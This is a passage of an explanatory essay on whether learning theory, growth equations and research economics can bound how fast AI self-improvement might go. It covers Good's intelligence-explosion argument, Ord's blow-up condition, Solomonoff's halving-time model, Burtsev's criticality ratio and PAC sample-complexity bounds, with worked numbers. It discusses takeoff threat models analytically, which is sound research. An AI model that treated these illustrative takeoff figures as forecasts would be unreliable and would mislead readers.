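# Whether learning theory or economic models can bound the speed of AI self-improvement

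## What it would take to bound the speed of self-improvement

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help more, though humans may still do part of the work. AI systems already do some of this by writing code for their successors and running some of the experiments. Forecasters disagree about how fast the loop could go. Some expect several years' worth of progress in a single year once AI does most of the research, while others expect the gains to dwindle.

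An upper bound on the speed of self-improvement would show that, under stated assumptions, improvement can go no faster than some rate. This would settle part of the argument about how fast AI could improve itself. Learning theory, computational complexity and the economics of research all offer candidate bounds, but each covers only part of the self-improvement loop.

### Good's argument and its missing step

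The argument for a very fast loop goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

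A machine that can design a better machine may design one that is only slightly better, and the successor may find the next improvement harder. Suppose the first redesign adds 10 per cent to some measure of ability, the next adds 5 per cent, the next 2.5, and so on, with each gain half the previous one. The series never stops, and every machine in it designs a better one, as I. J. Good's argument for an intelligence explosion requires, but the total gain never exceeds about 21 per cent.

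In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers named the missing premise the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems (quoted in Cunningham, 2026, *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*). Whether the thesis holds is an empirical question about research, which Good's definition doesn't answer. Economists have identified the same gap. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) says the explosion may not follow if ideas become harder to find or if a scarce input holds up the loop. Two of its authors also wrote a research note for METR (2026), an organisation that assesses risks from frontier AI. They write that the most uncertain relationship in their model is how far a rise in AI capability speeds up algorithmic progress, which is roughly the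 step Good skipped.

### The basic terms

METR's researchers point out that some writers use "recursive self-improvement" for any feedback from AI into AI development, while others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic use it for a system that designs its own successor with full autonomy. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) uses the broad sense, which includes loops where humans do almost everything and loops whose gains soon stop. The broad sense is safer for discussing speed, because a definition that requires acceleration excludes slow loops by definition.

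*Takeoff speed* is how quickly AI capabilities rise once AI does much of the research that improves AI. An older definition is based on economic growth instead. In 2018, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed calling takeoff slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles, and fast otherwise. The two measures can differ, since AI might become very good at improving algorithms well before it changes much in factories or hospitals.

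*Algorithmic efficiency*, written A, is the inverse of the computation needed to reach a fixed level of capability. For example, according to Cunningham and colleagues, better algorithms cut the training computation needed to match GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. By this measure, A rose 700-fold, or between nine and ten doublings.

*Research effort* is the combined input to AI research from human researchers, AI researchers and computation for experiments. An *elasticity* is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one per cent and the others stay fixed. If progress has an elasticity of 0.5 with respect to research effort, one per cent more effort makes progress about half a per cent faster, and doubling the effort makes it 41 per cent faster (two to the power 0.5 is 1.41). The standard economic model of research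 combines several such elasticities into the *returns to research*, r, the number of times A doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Growth is *self-sustaining acceleration* when its rate keeps rising even though human labour, computation and other outside inputs stay fixed.

### Theorems, calibrated models and forecasts

A theorem's conclusion is certain if its premises hold, so the only doubt is whether they describe a real system. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), a report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a case where they do not. If self-improvement is defined as growth in a program's Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that produces it), one can prove that an isolated deterministic program improves no faster than the logarithm of time. This is because the starting program and the number of steps so far, t,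 determine its later state, and writing down t takes only about log t digits. The bound would limit takeoff only if inventing powerful technology required growth in Kolmogorov complexity, which Yudkowsky calls "blatantly false".

In a calibrated model, the author chooses equations and then estimates their parameters from data. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* uses such a model to simulate a loop in which computation for experiments stays constant and research labour grows in proportion to the quality of AI software. Three parameters drive the results. Both the parameter estimates and the form of the equations are uncertain.

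A forecast adds judgements about what will happen and gives dates. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) estimated dates for milestones such as the full automation of coding. The December 2025 version put that milestone about three to five years later than the group's previous model had. Much of the shift came from changing one judgement about how much AI speeds up research before full automation. The group has kept revising its dates since.

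It is easy to confuse upper and lower bounds on speed. A proof that a learner needs at least a million examples sets a lower bound on examples, but an upper bound on speed if examples arrive at a limited rate. A proof that a million examples are enough sets a lower bound on speed, provided that the real system learns as well as the method in the proof.

An upper bound is harder to establish than a lower bound because it must cover every route to improvement, including routes nobody has thought of, while a lower bound needs only one. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses a model in which AI improves only its own efficiency as a rough lower bound, since the AI could also work on becoming more intelligent. Yudkowsky doubts that people can reliably bound the abilities of anything smarter than they are, and warns against using the human pace of research as a ceiling. Neurons fire at most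 about 200 times a second, and their signals travel at less than a millionth of the speed of light. Thinking a million times faster than humans therefore looks physically possible, and at that rate a year of thinking would take 31 seconds. But this applies only to thinking that does not have to wait for the outside world, and AI research involves a lot of waiting for experiments.

### Why a date needs every link

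Suppose that one round of improvement takes 3,000 experiments, that a laboratory runs 100 a day, and that each round raises algorithmic efficiency by 10 per cent. A round then lasts 30 days, and efficiency doubles after a little more than seven rounds. With N experiments per round, R experiments per day and a fractional gain of g per round:

doubling time = (N / R) × ln 2 / ln(1 + g)

The table keeps N at 3,000 and varies the rest.

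| Experiments per round | Experiments per day | Gain per round | Time to double efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 100 | 10% | 218 days |
| 3,000 | 1,000 | 10% | 22 days |
| 3,000 | 100 | 1% | 5.7 years |
| 3,000 | 100 | 10%, then half as much each round | never |

A proof that no method can complete a round with fewer than 3,000 experiments would be remarkable, but it would not rule out any row of the table. Most formal results about self-improvement have this limitation. A sample-complexity theorem, which concerns the number of examples a learner needs, constrains N but not how many experiments the hardware can run per day or how much a successful round helps the next one.

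The links also affect one another. A better system may need fewer experiments and run more of them per day, which would make each round shorter. Growth can pass every finite level before a fixed date only if the rounds shrink towards zero quickly enough.

A multiplication factor above one shows that a nuclear chain reaction will grow, but its speed also depends on how long the neutrons take to appear. Yudkowsky gives the example of the first human-made chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It was that slow because 0.6 per cent of the neutrons came late, from the decay of fission products. If the prompt neutrons alone had reached the same factor, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second.

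Forecasts have failed before because a link was missing. The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the computing power of a human brain and extrapolated hardware trends to predict when machines would match it. Supercomputers reached that level in 2008, several years earlier than he predicted, but human-level AI did not arrive with them. Moravec was roughly right about the hardware link but had no link for software. As Yudkowsky points out, multiplying a predictable number by an unpredictable one gives an unpredictable number.

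### What counts as twice as good

Algorithmic efficiency doubles when the same result takes half the computation. But capability has no agreed unit, so even the shape of its growth curve depends on how one measures it.

Chess is the clearest example of how the same progress can be linear on one scale and exponential on another. Elo ratings are designed so that the difference between two players' ratings determines the odds of winning, with 400 points corresponding to odds of ten to one. If a program gains 50 points every year, its Elo rating grows linearly, while its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially, by a third every year. As *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* explains, Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, in which the ratio between two players' strengths equals the odds.

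Yudkowsky compares two chess programs. Deep Blue had a rating of about 2,700, and Deep Rybka 3 later reached 3,202 on about a fifth of the computing power. The size of that improvement depends on how it is measured. Deep Rybka 3's rating is 19 per cent higher, but this percentage means little because the zero of the Elo scale is arbitrary. Measured by the odds that the ratings imply, 18 to one, it is 18 times better.

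Whether the returns to computing power look poor depends on how performance is measured. A common argument against fast takeoff is that exponentially more computing power yields only linear gains in performance. In chess, a fixed program gains roughly the same number of Elo points each time its computing power doubles, which fits the argument. But each doubling also multiplies the program's odds of beating a given opponent by a roughly constant factor. Anyone who calls these returns poor needs to explain why rating points matter more than odds.

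A measure with a ceiling can make steady progress look like a slowdown. If a system's error rate falls from 10 per cent to 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent, its accuracy rises by 9 points and then by only 0.9, but it gains one "nine" of reliability each time (90, 99, 99.9 per cent). *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) compares two developers who benefit from the same progress in chips and algorithms, one increasing its spending on computation exponentially and the other on a fixed budget. The paper proves that the gap between them eventually vanishes on any measure with a ceiling. On a measure without one, given some regularity in its growth, the gap vanishes only if the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of computation, which rises by the same small amount each time computation is *squared*. The developer with the fixed budget therefore eventually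 catches up in accuracy but never in nines, although both measures describe the same two systems.

Some conclusions hold whichever scale is used. Elo and strength grow without limit together, so if one passed every finite level before a fixed date, the other would too. This is not true of accuracy and time between failures. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes a system whose mean time between failures goes to infinity on a certain date only because its reliability on some set of tasks reaches 100 per cent. An upper bound on speed therefore means little without a stated scale. Algorithmic efficiency avoids much of this difficulty, which is one reason economists like it, but it measures the compute needed for a given ability, so a model built on it describes an explosion of efficiency or of cheap labour rather than of intelligence.

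### Yudkowsky's open problem

In his 2013 report, Yudkowsky tried to make Good's argument testable with evidence. He recast the question as one about *returns on cognitive reinvestment*, or how much more ability a system gains by using its existing abilities to get larger or faster computers or better algorithms.

Yudkowsky sketches three answers. In the "fizzle", an amount of work w yields a gain of only log w, and reinvesting that gain yields log(w + log w). With w at 1,000 and natural logarithms, the first three rounds give 6.908, 6.915 and 6.915 to three decimal places, so reinvesting adds almost nothing. In the "combustion", AI joins a world economy that has long reinvested its discoveries and grown roughly exponentially, and growth speeds up gradually. Yudkowsky attributes roughly this view to the economist Robin Hanson. The "explosion" rests on the idea that an AI could put the proceeds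 of its inventions into bigger or faster brains, which humans have never been able to do.

All three seem to have historical support. Intel put exponentially more money and researchers into each generation of chips, and the chips improved faster than the investment grew. The number of scientific papers has doubled about every 27 years, yet Yudkowsky suspects that many fields advance no faster as a result. The human cortex has about four times the volume of a chimpanzee's, and humans seem to get far more than four times as much use from it. People can easily choose whichever case fits their own view of AI as the right precedent.

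Yudkowsky asked each side to express its view as growth curves that relate cumulative investment to output precisely enough to calculate the consequences. Each side should also specify which past observations would falsify which curves. For instance, someone who believes that linear gains in intelligence take exponentially larger brains has to reconcile that with the differences in brain size and intelligence between humans and chimpanzees. Later steps would put the rival curves into a common model and compare them with the historical record.

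Yudkowsky expected history to rule out most regular curves that do not end in an explosion. That is a strong claim to base on historical cases that measure different inputs, including evolutionary time, engineers' hours and money. How any of these converts into AI research effort is disputed. The hominid record concerns how much natural selection was needed to produce a better brain, and it contains no case of a brain designing its successor. Yudkowsky had more modest hopes for the formal project, which he thought might answer a few yes-or-no questions but not predict when the explosion would happen, because that depends on too many unknowns at once.

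Economists have since taken up part of the task with growth models of AI research, but theory is still a small part of the wider literature on self-improving AI. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) sorted 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 into five families. The smallest, on foundations, limits and safety, had 60 papers, compared with 393 on systems that improve themselves while in use. Some of the 60 are about safety or governance rather than bounds. The proportions partly reflect the survey's search terms, and the survey covered only arXiv preprints, whereas much of the economic work on takeoff appears elsewhere as working papers and web reports. Chen and colleagues still think the shortage of theory is real. They suggest it exists partly because experiments are quick and publishable wherever a program can check the answers, as in coding and mathematics, while neither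 benchmarks nor product plans reward theoretical work.

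## Growth equations and the time one round of improvement takes

Growth curves of the kind Yudkowsky asked for usually start from a differential equation, which gives the speed of improvement at every level of ability. The most common is

dA/dt = kA^p

where A is algorithmic efficiency or another measure of what the AI can do, dA/dt is the rate at which A rises, and k is a constant. The exponent p, which economists derive from the returns to research, sets the strength of the feedback. When A doubles, improvement becomes 2^p times as fast.

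The value of p determines how the doubling time of A changes. When p is 1, every doubling takes equally long and A grows exponentially. When p is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the one before. At p = 0.5 it takes 41 per cent longer, and A grows roughly with the square of time. When p is above 1, each doubling is shorter than the one before by a constant ratio. At p = 2 that ratio is one half, so if the first doubling takes a year, all the later ones together take only one more year (1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 and so on). *Singular growth* is growth that, in the model, passes every finite level before a fixed date, which in this example is the end of the second year.

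Any exponent above 1 makes A reach infinity in a finite time. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, Moravec (2003) wrote the exponent as 1 + 1/n and found that, with k = 1 and A starting at 1, A reaches infinity at time n. With time in years, an exponent of 2 gives one year, 1.1 gives ten and 1.01 gives a hundred. The hundred-year figure has little physical meaning, because A would already have grown by a factor of 10^30 after 50 years.

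### The blow-up condition

A power law is convenient, but nothing about AI research guarantees it. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord lets the speed of improvement be any function of A:

dA/dt = f(A)

At level A, a small gain dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times from the starting level A₀ to infinity gives

T = ∫ dA / f(A), from A₀ to ∞

If the integral converges to a finite value, A passes every finite level before time T and growth is singular. If it diverges, A eventually reaches every level but remains finite at any given time. Ord calls convergence the *blow-up condition*. The function f must also stay positive, because improvement stops at any level where f(A) falls to zero.

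For a power law, the integral converges exactly when p is above 1, so all growth faster than exponential is singular. Some other functions give faster-than-exponential growth without a singularity. If f(A) = A log A, the percentage growth rate is log A, which keeps rising, so A grows faster than any exponential. But substituting u = log A turns the integral into ∫ du/u, which equals log u and increases without limit, so A is finite at every date. A grows as a double exponential. Starting from 2.7, it reaches 15 after one unit of time, about 1,600 after two and 530 million after three. If f(A) = A(log A)², growth is singular again, because the integral becomes ∫ du/u², which converges.

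| Speed of improvement, f(A) | How A grows | Singular? |
|---|---|---|
| constant | in a straight line | no |
| √A | with the square of time | no |
| A | exponentially | no |
| A log A | as a double exponential | no |
| A (log A)² | as e^(1/(T − t)) | yes |
| A^1.001 | as 1/(T − t)^1000 | yes |
| A² | as 1/(T − t) | yes |

Ord thinks A log A could describe a real research community. If A is the number of AI researchers, and each one's contribution rises with the logarithm of A because they learn a little from one another, total progress follows A log A. He admits that the range between exponential and singular growth is narrow in these equations, and that with slightly diminishing returns, growth would fall outside that range.

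An earlier model shows how easily a change in assumptions can turn exponential growth into singular growth. Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, assumed that computers create knowledge at a rate proportional to their total speed. If total speed is proportional to knowledge, both grow exponentially. But if the speed of each computer and the number of computers are both proportional to knowledge, total speed grows with the square of knowledge, and both become infinite in a finite time.

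### Improvement in rounds

All these equations assume that every small improvement speeds up research immediately. In practice, a laboratory has to design, train and test a new model before that model can help build the next one. The *generation time* is the time one full round of this process takes.

Suppose A starts at 1 and each round of improvement adds A² to it. A grows to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and, after the fifth round, more than 3 million. Under the corresponding differential equation, dA/dt = A², A reaches infinity at time 1. With discrete rounds, A is still finite after any finite number of rounds, so it can reach infinity by a given date only if infinitely many rounds take place before then.

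Ord turns this into a theorem. Let round n last for a time Tₙ and raise A by a finite gain Gₙ, which takes effect when the round ends. Growth is singular if and only if

T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite, and G₁ + G₂ + G₃ + … is infinite.

If the generation times have an infinite sum, only finitely many rounds end before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so A is finite on that date. If the gains have a finite sum, A never exceeds its starting level plus that sum. Singular growth therefore requires the generation times to have a finite sum and the gains to have an infinite sum. These conditions are also sufficient. If the generation times sum to S and the gains sum to infinity, A passes any finite level after finitely many rounds, all of which end before time S.

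If the time per round shrinks too slowly, growth is not singular, however large the gain from each round. Ord gives two examples, worked out here with numbers. In the first, round n takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. Starting from 1, A goes to 2, 8, 2,048 and then a number with 620 digits, all in 25 months. This growth is still not singular, because 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … has an infinite sum, so infinitely many rounds would take infinitely long. In the second, round n takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds only 1/n to A. This growth is singular, and A reaches infinity in about a century, but it takes nine and a half years to rise by 10 and about 64 years to rise by 100. Whether growth is singular can therefore be a poor guide to how fast it is over any period that people care about.

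### Solomonoff's halving times

The idea that AI could shorten its own rounds is four decades old. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, noted that the cost of computing halved about every four years. He argued that once machines doubled the effective size of the computer science community, the halving time would itself halve, to two years. His model has two equations:

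dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = ac

Here c is the size of the community, people and machines together, starting at 1. Computing power per dollar is x, also starting at 1, R is the rate of spending on AI, and a is a constant that matches the four-year halving time. Combining the two gives

dc/dt = a(c² − 1)/2 + R

Because of the c² term, c reaches infinity in a finite time for any positive spending. If R is 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys machines equal to the whole human community, and c reaches infinity after about four and a half years. With a tenth of that spending it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth it takes about 21 and a half, only about five times as long as when R is 1.

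Solomonoff wrote that infinities in science usually mean the equations are breaking down, and he predicted growth of at least a hundredfold within the 11 years rather than an actual infinity. Even this prediction requires the equations to hold almost until the infinity. In the 11-year case, c passes 10 about 14 months before that point and 100 only about six weeks before it.

*The Singularity* (Chalmers 2010) quotes a simpler version, written by Yudkowsky in 1996, in which growth happens in rounds. Computing speed doubles after two years, again after one more year, again after another six months, and so on. The generation times add up to four years (2 + 1 + 1/2 + …) and the gains add up to infinity, so both of Ord's conditions hold and growth is singular at year four. Chalmers adds that if each generation were also 10 per cent more intelligent, intelligence would pass every finite level by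 the same date.

The tenth round in this sequence lasts 34 hours and the twentieth lasts two minutes. By then the AI designers think half a million times faster than at the start, so they can do two years' worth of thinking in two minutes. But they also have to make the new computers in that time, and faster thinking does not speed up a chip factory by the same factor. Chalmers says that the laws of physics rule out continuing the sequence indefinitely, though he thinks speed and intelligence might still go far beyond the human level.

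### A floor under the generation time

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can come arbitrarily close to zero. A round of improvement takes decades if it requires a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines, and months if it requires better pretraining. An AI agent can redesign its own scaffold, the software that surrounds the model, in seconds, but this changes only a small part of what makes it good at research, and the gains soon run out if the model stays the same. Ord's view is a judgement about engineering, not part of the theorem. It gives a reason to expect a minimum generation time, but no estimate of how short that minimum is.

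A floor on the time each round takes, combined with a limit on how much each round multiplies A, gives an upper bound on speed. If every round takes at least a month and multiplies A by at most 1.5, A can grow by a factor of at most 1.5^12, or about 130, in a year. With a floor of one week, the limit would be more than a billionfold. A floor alone excludes singular growth but sets no maximum speed. If each monthly round adds A² to A, as in the earlier example, A goes from 1 to more than 3 million in five months.

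Doubling times are a poor substitute for generation times. If the gain per round keeps growing, the doubling time can fall towards zero while every round still takes a month. Suppose A grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next, 30 per cent in the next, and so on. A then rises about 310-fold in the first year and stays finite on every date, but anyone who assumes a power law would take this pattern as a sign of singular growth. Ord suggests that governments could require the leading laboratories to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning.

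None of this makes self-improvement slow enough to be safe. At 130-fold a year, the 700-fold gain in algorithmic efficiency that Cunningham and colleagues report for 2019 to 2026 would take about 16 months. Ord points out that even a constant speed-up could be dangerous. If AI made research ten times faster without otherwise changing the growth curve, safety researchers and governments would have a year to respond to each decade's worth of progress.

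### Local and global evidence

Researchers can measure how fast AI improves only over the range of abilities it has already reached, but the blow-up condition depends on f(A) all the way to infinity. Suppose perfect measurements from A = 1 to A = 1,000 showed that improvement followed A² exactly. They would fit a future in which that pattern continues and ability becomes infinite in finite time. They would also fit one in which improvement beyond 1,000 is proportional to A and growth becomes exponential. Similarly, a record of √A so far would not rule out a steeper law later, and any finite list of generation times could begin a series with a finite or an infinite sum.

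Even an elasticity that stays above 1 forever would not prove that growth becomes singular. If A grows at the rate A log A, the elasticity of that rate with respect to A is 1 + 1/log A, which is always above 1, but growth is never singular. At A = 22,000 the elasticity is 1.1, the same as for the rate A^1.1, which does give singular growth.

Assuming a functional form, such as a power law, removes the ambiguity, but much of the conclusion then comes from the assumption. The result also depends on very small differences in the exponent. If A and k both start at 1, exponents of 0.99 and 1.01 give values of A after ten years of about 14,000 and 38,000 respectively. That gap is modest after so much growth, given how roughly anyone can measure AI capability, but only the larger exponent gives singular growth. Ord still counts an elasticity above 1 as some evidence for singular growth. He would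 also look at how the elasticity is changing and at how far and how quickly the generation time can fall.

World population shows the risk of extrapolating from an equation that fits past data well. The economist Michael Kremer explained population's long acceleration with a loop in which more people produce more inventions, and better technology supports more people. Population then grows at a rate proportional to its square, so it follows a hyperbola that reaches infinity at a fixed date. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) reports that several authors found a good fit to such a curve, but that population has departed from it since about 1970. One proposed correction removes the infinity by adding a limit on how fast humans can reproduce. The simple equation had fit a long stretch of history well without that limit.

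The economic record can also be read in more than one way. Robin Hanson fitted estimates of world output over two million years with three exponential modes for hunting, farming and industry, with doubling times of 224,000, 909 and 6.3 years. According to Sandberg, a hyperbola fitted worse. Hanson's curve allows for another jump to a much faster mode, but it contains no singularity.

Sandberg describes economists who rule out singularities from the start, accepting a growth law only if knowledge never becomes infinite in finite time and never starts from zero at a finite date in the past. Among power laws, only p = 1 (exponential growth) meets both conditions. He objects that a model can be useful without holding for all time, and that an equation with a singularity may describe growth accurately until a factor it omits becomes dominant.

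### Physical limits as terms in the equation

A physical limit usually enters a growth equation as a term that is negligible at first and dominates later. The standard example is logistic growth:

dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K)

where K is the ceiling. If K is a million, the extra term slows growth by only 0.1 per cent when A is 1,000. A distant ceiling therefore excludes singular growth but says almost nothing about speed in the meantime.

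The limits set by fundamental physics are very distant. Sandberg cites the Bekenstein bound, which limits the information that a system of given size and energy can hold. For a mass of one kilogram and a radius of one metre, the bound is about 10^43 bits. A one-terabyte memory would have to double about 100 times to reach it. The speed of light imposes another limit, since the volume that a civilisation can reach grows at most with the cube of time. Growth that needs more matter or energy must eventually slow to that pace, but this does not constrain AI research in the next few years.

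Limits on how fast A can grow take effect before limits on how high it can go. If the generation time reaches a minimum while each round still multiplies A by a constant factor, growth becomes a fast exponential. Ord sketches a sequence in which growth is first exponential at the speed of human research. It then accelerates while AI shortens the rounds, becomes exponential again at machine speed when they can get no shorter, and flattens as A nears its ceiling.

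Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, try to derive limits from quantities that a data centre can measure, such as power and bandwidth. They start from Landauer's principle, which sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. At room temperature, a gigawatt could erase at most about 3.5 × 10^29 bits a second. They multiply the limit on bits by a constant for how much capability each bit can yield, and by a function Φ(I) through which present capability I raises the gain. The result is a ceiling on the speed of improvement:

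dI/dt ≤ Φ(I) × φ(t)

where φ(t) combines the limits from power, bandwidth and memory. They prove that if φ(t) has a finite total over every finite period, and the integral of 1/Φ(I) diverges, growth cannot be singular.

The proof is sound, but whether it rules out singular growth depends on the assumption about Φ. If Φ(I) grows no faster than in proportion to I, limited power rules out singular growth. If it grows as I², the inequality allows singular growth even at constant power, because the power limit affects only the constant multiplying I². Nobody knows how much capability a bit can yield, so the Landauer limit does not give a usable number for the maximum speed either.

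Other parts of the framework are weaker. One theorem covers systems whose improvement follows a power law with an exponent above 1 once capability passes a threshold. For a system that starts below the threshold, the stated time limit is negative, and the argument does not show that the system ever reaches the threshold. Jafari and colleagues also propose testing for singular growth by estimating whether an elasticity exceeds 1, but such an estimate is only local evidence. Monotone rescaling of the benchmark losses can also change these elasticities, although they say it does not. For example, progress that is exponential in chess strength is linear in Elo points, so the elasticity is 1 on the first scale and 0 on the second.

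### Gain, hardening and delay

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, asks whether a small extra improvement grows or fades as it passes through the research loop. He measures capability on a logarithmic scale, by the fall in the cost of completing a fixed set of tasks. His model then compares the help that an improvement gives to later research with the extra difficulty of the next advance:

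R = χa / σ

The gain, a, is how much an improvement in AI raises the productivity of later research before any losses. The fraction χ is the share of that gain that remains after testing, training and deployment. The hardening rate, σ, is how quickly further progress becomes more difficult. Suppose a 1 per cent improvement makes later research 0.6 per cent more productive after all losses and the next advance 0.4 per cent harder. The ratio of these two figures, R, is then 1.5. The effect of an improvement compounds when R is above 1, as it is here, and fades when R is below 1.

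The delay between an improvement and its benefit to later research limits how fast this compounding can go. For a delay of τ, the rate is always below ln R / τ. With R at 1.5 and a delay of six months, an extra improvement can grow at most 2.25-fold in a year, however much a laboratory spends on research. Total capability can rise faster, because ordinary research also contributes and more spending speeds that research up. Burtsev therefore warns that rapid progress is not evidence that R exceeds 1, and that a loop with R above 1 may at first look like ordinary progress.

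An R above 1 also does not imply singular growth, because R describes only the present state of the loop. If capability approaches the limit of what current methods can achieve, σ rises without bound and R falls below 1 again, unless a new method moves the limit. The fixed delay alone also rules out singular growth, for much the same reason that a minimum generation time does.

The timelines in Burtsev's simulations depend heavily on the gain, which has not been measured. He places human-level AI halfway to the limit of current methods and superintelligence at 80 per cent of the way. Without feedback, human-level AI takes 24 years, a figure he chose to match expert surveys, and superintelligence takes another 72. With the strongest feedback he tries, human-level AI takes 4.5 years and superintelligence less than half a year more. Feedback too weak for R ever to reach 1 still brings superintelligence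 forward by about 22 years. These years are not forecasts, because Burtsev says existing data do not determine the gain, the surviving share or the hardening rate, and he chose values to illustrate different kinds of behaviour.

Measuring R inside one laboratory might not be enough either, because laboratories learn from one another. Suppose two laboratories each have an R of 0.6 from their own work, and each gains another 0.6 from the other's improvements. Their combined R is 1.2, so improvements would compound across the industry, even though measuring either laboratory alone would suggest that its gains fade.

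## How much data learning requires

Each round of improvement includes gathering evidence about which changes to a model work. Growth equations represent this step as a constant or a delay. Learning theory can be more specific, since for some problems one can prove that any learner needs at least a certain number of examples.

### Probably approximately correct learning

The standard framework is *probably approximately correct* (PAC) learning, which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. A learner receives random examples from some source, each with its correct label, such as medical scans labelled for whether they show a certain abnormality. The learner then produces a rule for labelling new cases from the same source, and the rule's error is the probability that it mislabels such a case. A PAC learner must achieve an error of at most ε ("approximately correct") with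 a probability of at least 1 − δ ("probably", because an unlucky sample can mislead any learner).

A learner chooses a rule from a set called its *hypothesis class*. The *VC dimension* of the class, written d, is the largest number of points that its rules can label in every possible way. For example, if each rule gives 1 to every number above some threshold and 0 to the rest, the rules can give a single point either label. They cannot give 1 to the smaller of two points and 0 to the larger, so d is 1. If each rule instead gives 1 to every number inside some interval and 0 to the rest, the rules can label two points in all four ways. They cannot give 1 to the outer two of three points and 0 to the middle one, so d is 2.

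*Sample complexity* is the number of examples that a learner needs to reach a given ε and δ, whatever the source and whichever rule in the class is the true one. When the class contains a perfect rule, the sample complexity is of order

(d + log(1/δ)) / ε

The lower bound dates from the 1980s, but the best upper bounds exceeded it by a logarithmic or nearly logarithmic factor until *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* (Hanneke, 2015) closed the gap. Hanneke's learner trains many classifiers on overlapping parts of the data and takes a majority vote.

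When the class may not contain a perfect rule, the learner can only try to come within ε of the best rule available. The denominator then becomes ε², which at ε = 0.01 means 100 times as many examples. More are needed because the learner may have to distinguish between rules that are almost equally good, just as it takes thousands of tosses to tell a fair coin from one that lands heads 51 per cent of the time.

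Noise-free labels sometimes avoid this 1/ε² growth in the number of examples. Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning*, studied cases where every input has one fixed correct label but no rule in the class gets them all right. If any two rules in the class disagree on at most K inputs, the number of examples needed grows as 1/ε, multiplied by a factor that rises with the cube root of K. But K is infinite for many ordinary classes, including thresholds on a line, and for those the number still grows as 1/ε².

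### Why the lower bound holds

The proof uses a source in which informative examples are rare. *Optimal Quantum Sample Complexity of Learning Algorithms* (2016) gives a version that is easy to illustrate with numbers. With d = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, the source draws from 1,000 points that the class can label in every possible way. One point appears 96 per cent of the time, and the other 999 share the remaining 4 per cent equally.

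Any combination of labels on the 999 rare points fits some rule in the class, so the labels the learner has seen do not help it predict the others, and on those it can do no better than guessing at random. If it has seen only half of the rare points, the other half make up 2 per cent of all cases. It will get about half of those wrong, so its error is about 1 per cent. To get the error that low, it has to see around 500 rare points. Only one example in 25 is rare and some of those are repeats, so this takes about 17,000 examples.

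The general theorem that Hanneke quotes gives a weaker lower bound of (d − 1)/(32ε) examples, or about 3,100 here. A separate bound depends on the confidence required. A learner that must be 99 per cent sure it has not missed a region with a probability of 1 per cent needs about 460 examples, and each tenfold reduction in the allowed chance of missing it adds about 230.

The argument holds regardless of how the learner works or how fast it computes, so it would also apply to a superintelligent system learning from the same coin tosses. This is why the result looks like a promising source of upper bounds on the speed of self-improvement.

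### From examples to days

With d = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, the number of examples required is d/ε = 100,000, up to a constant factor. Suppose each example is the result of an experiment that takes an hour, and a laboratory can run 100 at a time. Collecting the examples then takes 1,000 hours, or about 42 days. The table gives the time under other assumptions, along with the time for the proved minimum of (d − 1)/(32ε) examples.

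| VC dimension | Time per example | Examples at once | Time for d/ε examples | Time for the proved minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 hour | 100 | 42 days | 32 hours |
| 100 | 1 hour | 100 | 4 days | 4 hours |
| 1,000 | 1 second | 100 | 17 minutes | 32 seconds |
| 1,000 | 1 hour | 10,000 | 10 hours | 1 hour |
| 1,000 | 30 days | 100 | 82 years | 2.6 years |

As in the earlier example of 3,000 experiments per round, a theorem can supply only the number of examples, not how long each one takes or how many can be collected at once. PAC examples are independent, so a laboratory with enough equipment could collect all 100,000 in the time that one takes. Even the number of examples depends on d, which describes how much the learner does not know in advance.

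If no rule in the class is perfect, the learner needs d/ε² examples, or 10 million, and the time in the first row rises from 42 days to more than 11 years.

### Smooth functions and scaling laws

A second family of results concerns learners that estimate a quantity instead of choosing between two labels. Suppose the quantity is a function of d inputs, where d now stands for the input dimension and not the VC dimension, and let s measure the function's smoothness, roughly the number of times one can differentiate it. In 1982 the statistician Charles Stone proved that the best achievable squared error, for the hardest function of that smoothness, shrinks with the number of examples n as

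n^(−2s/(2s + d))

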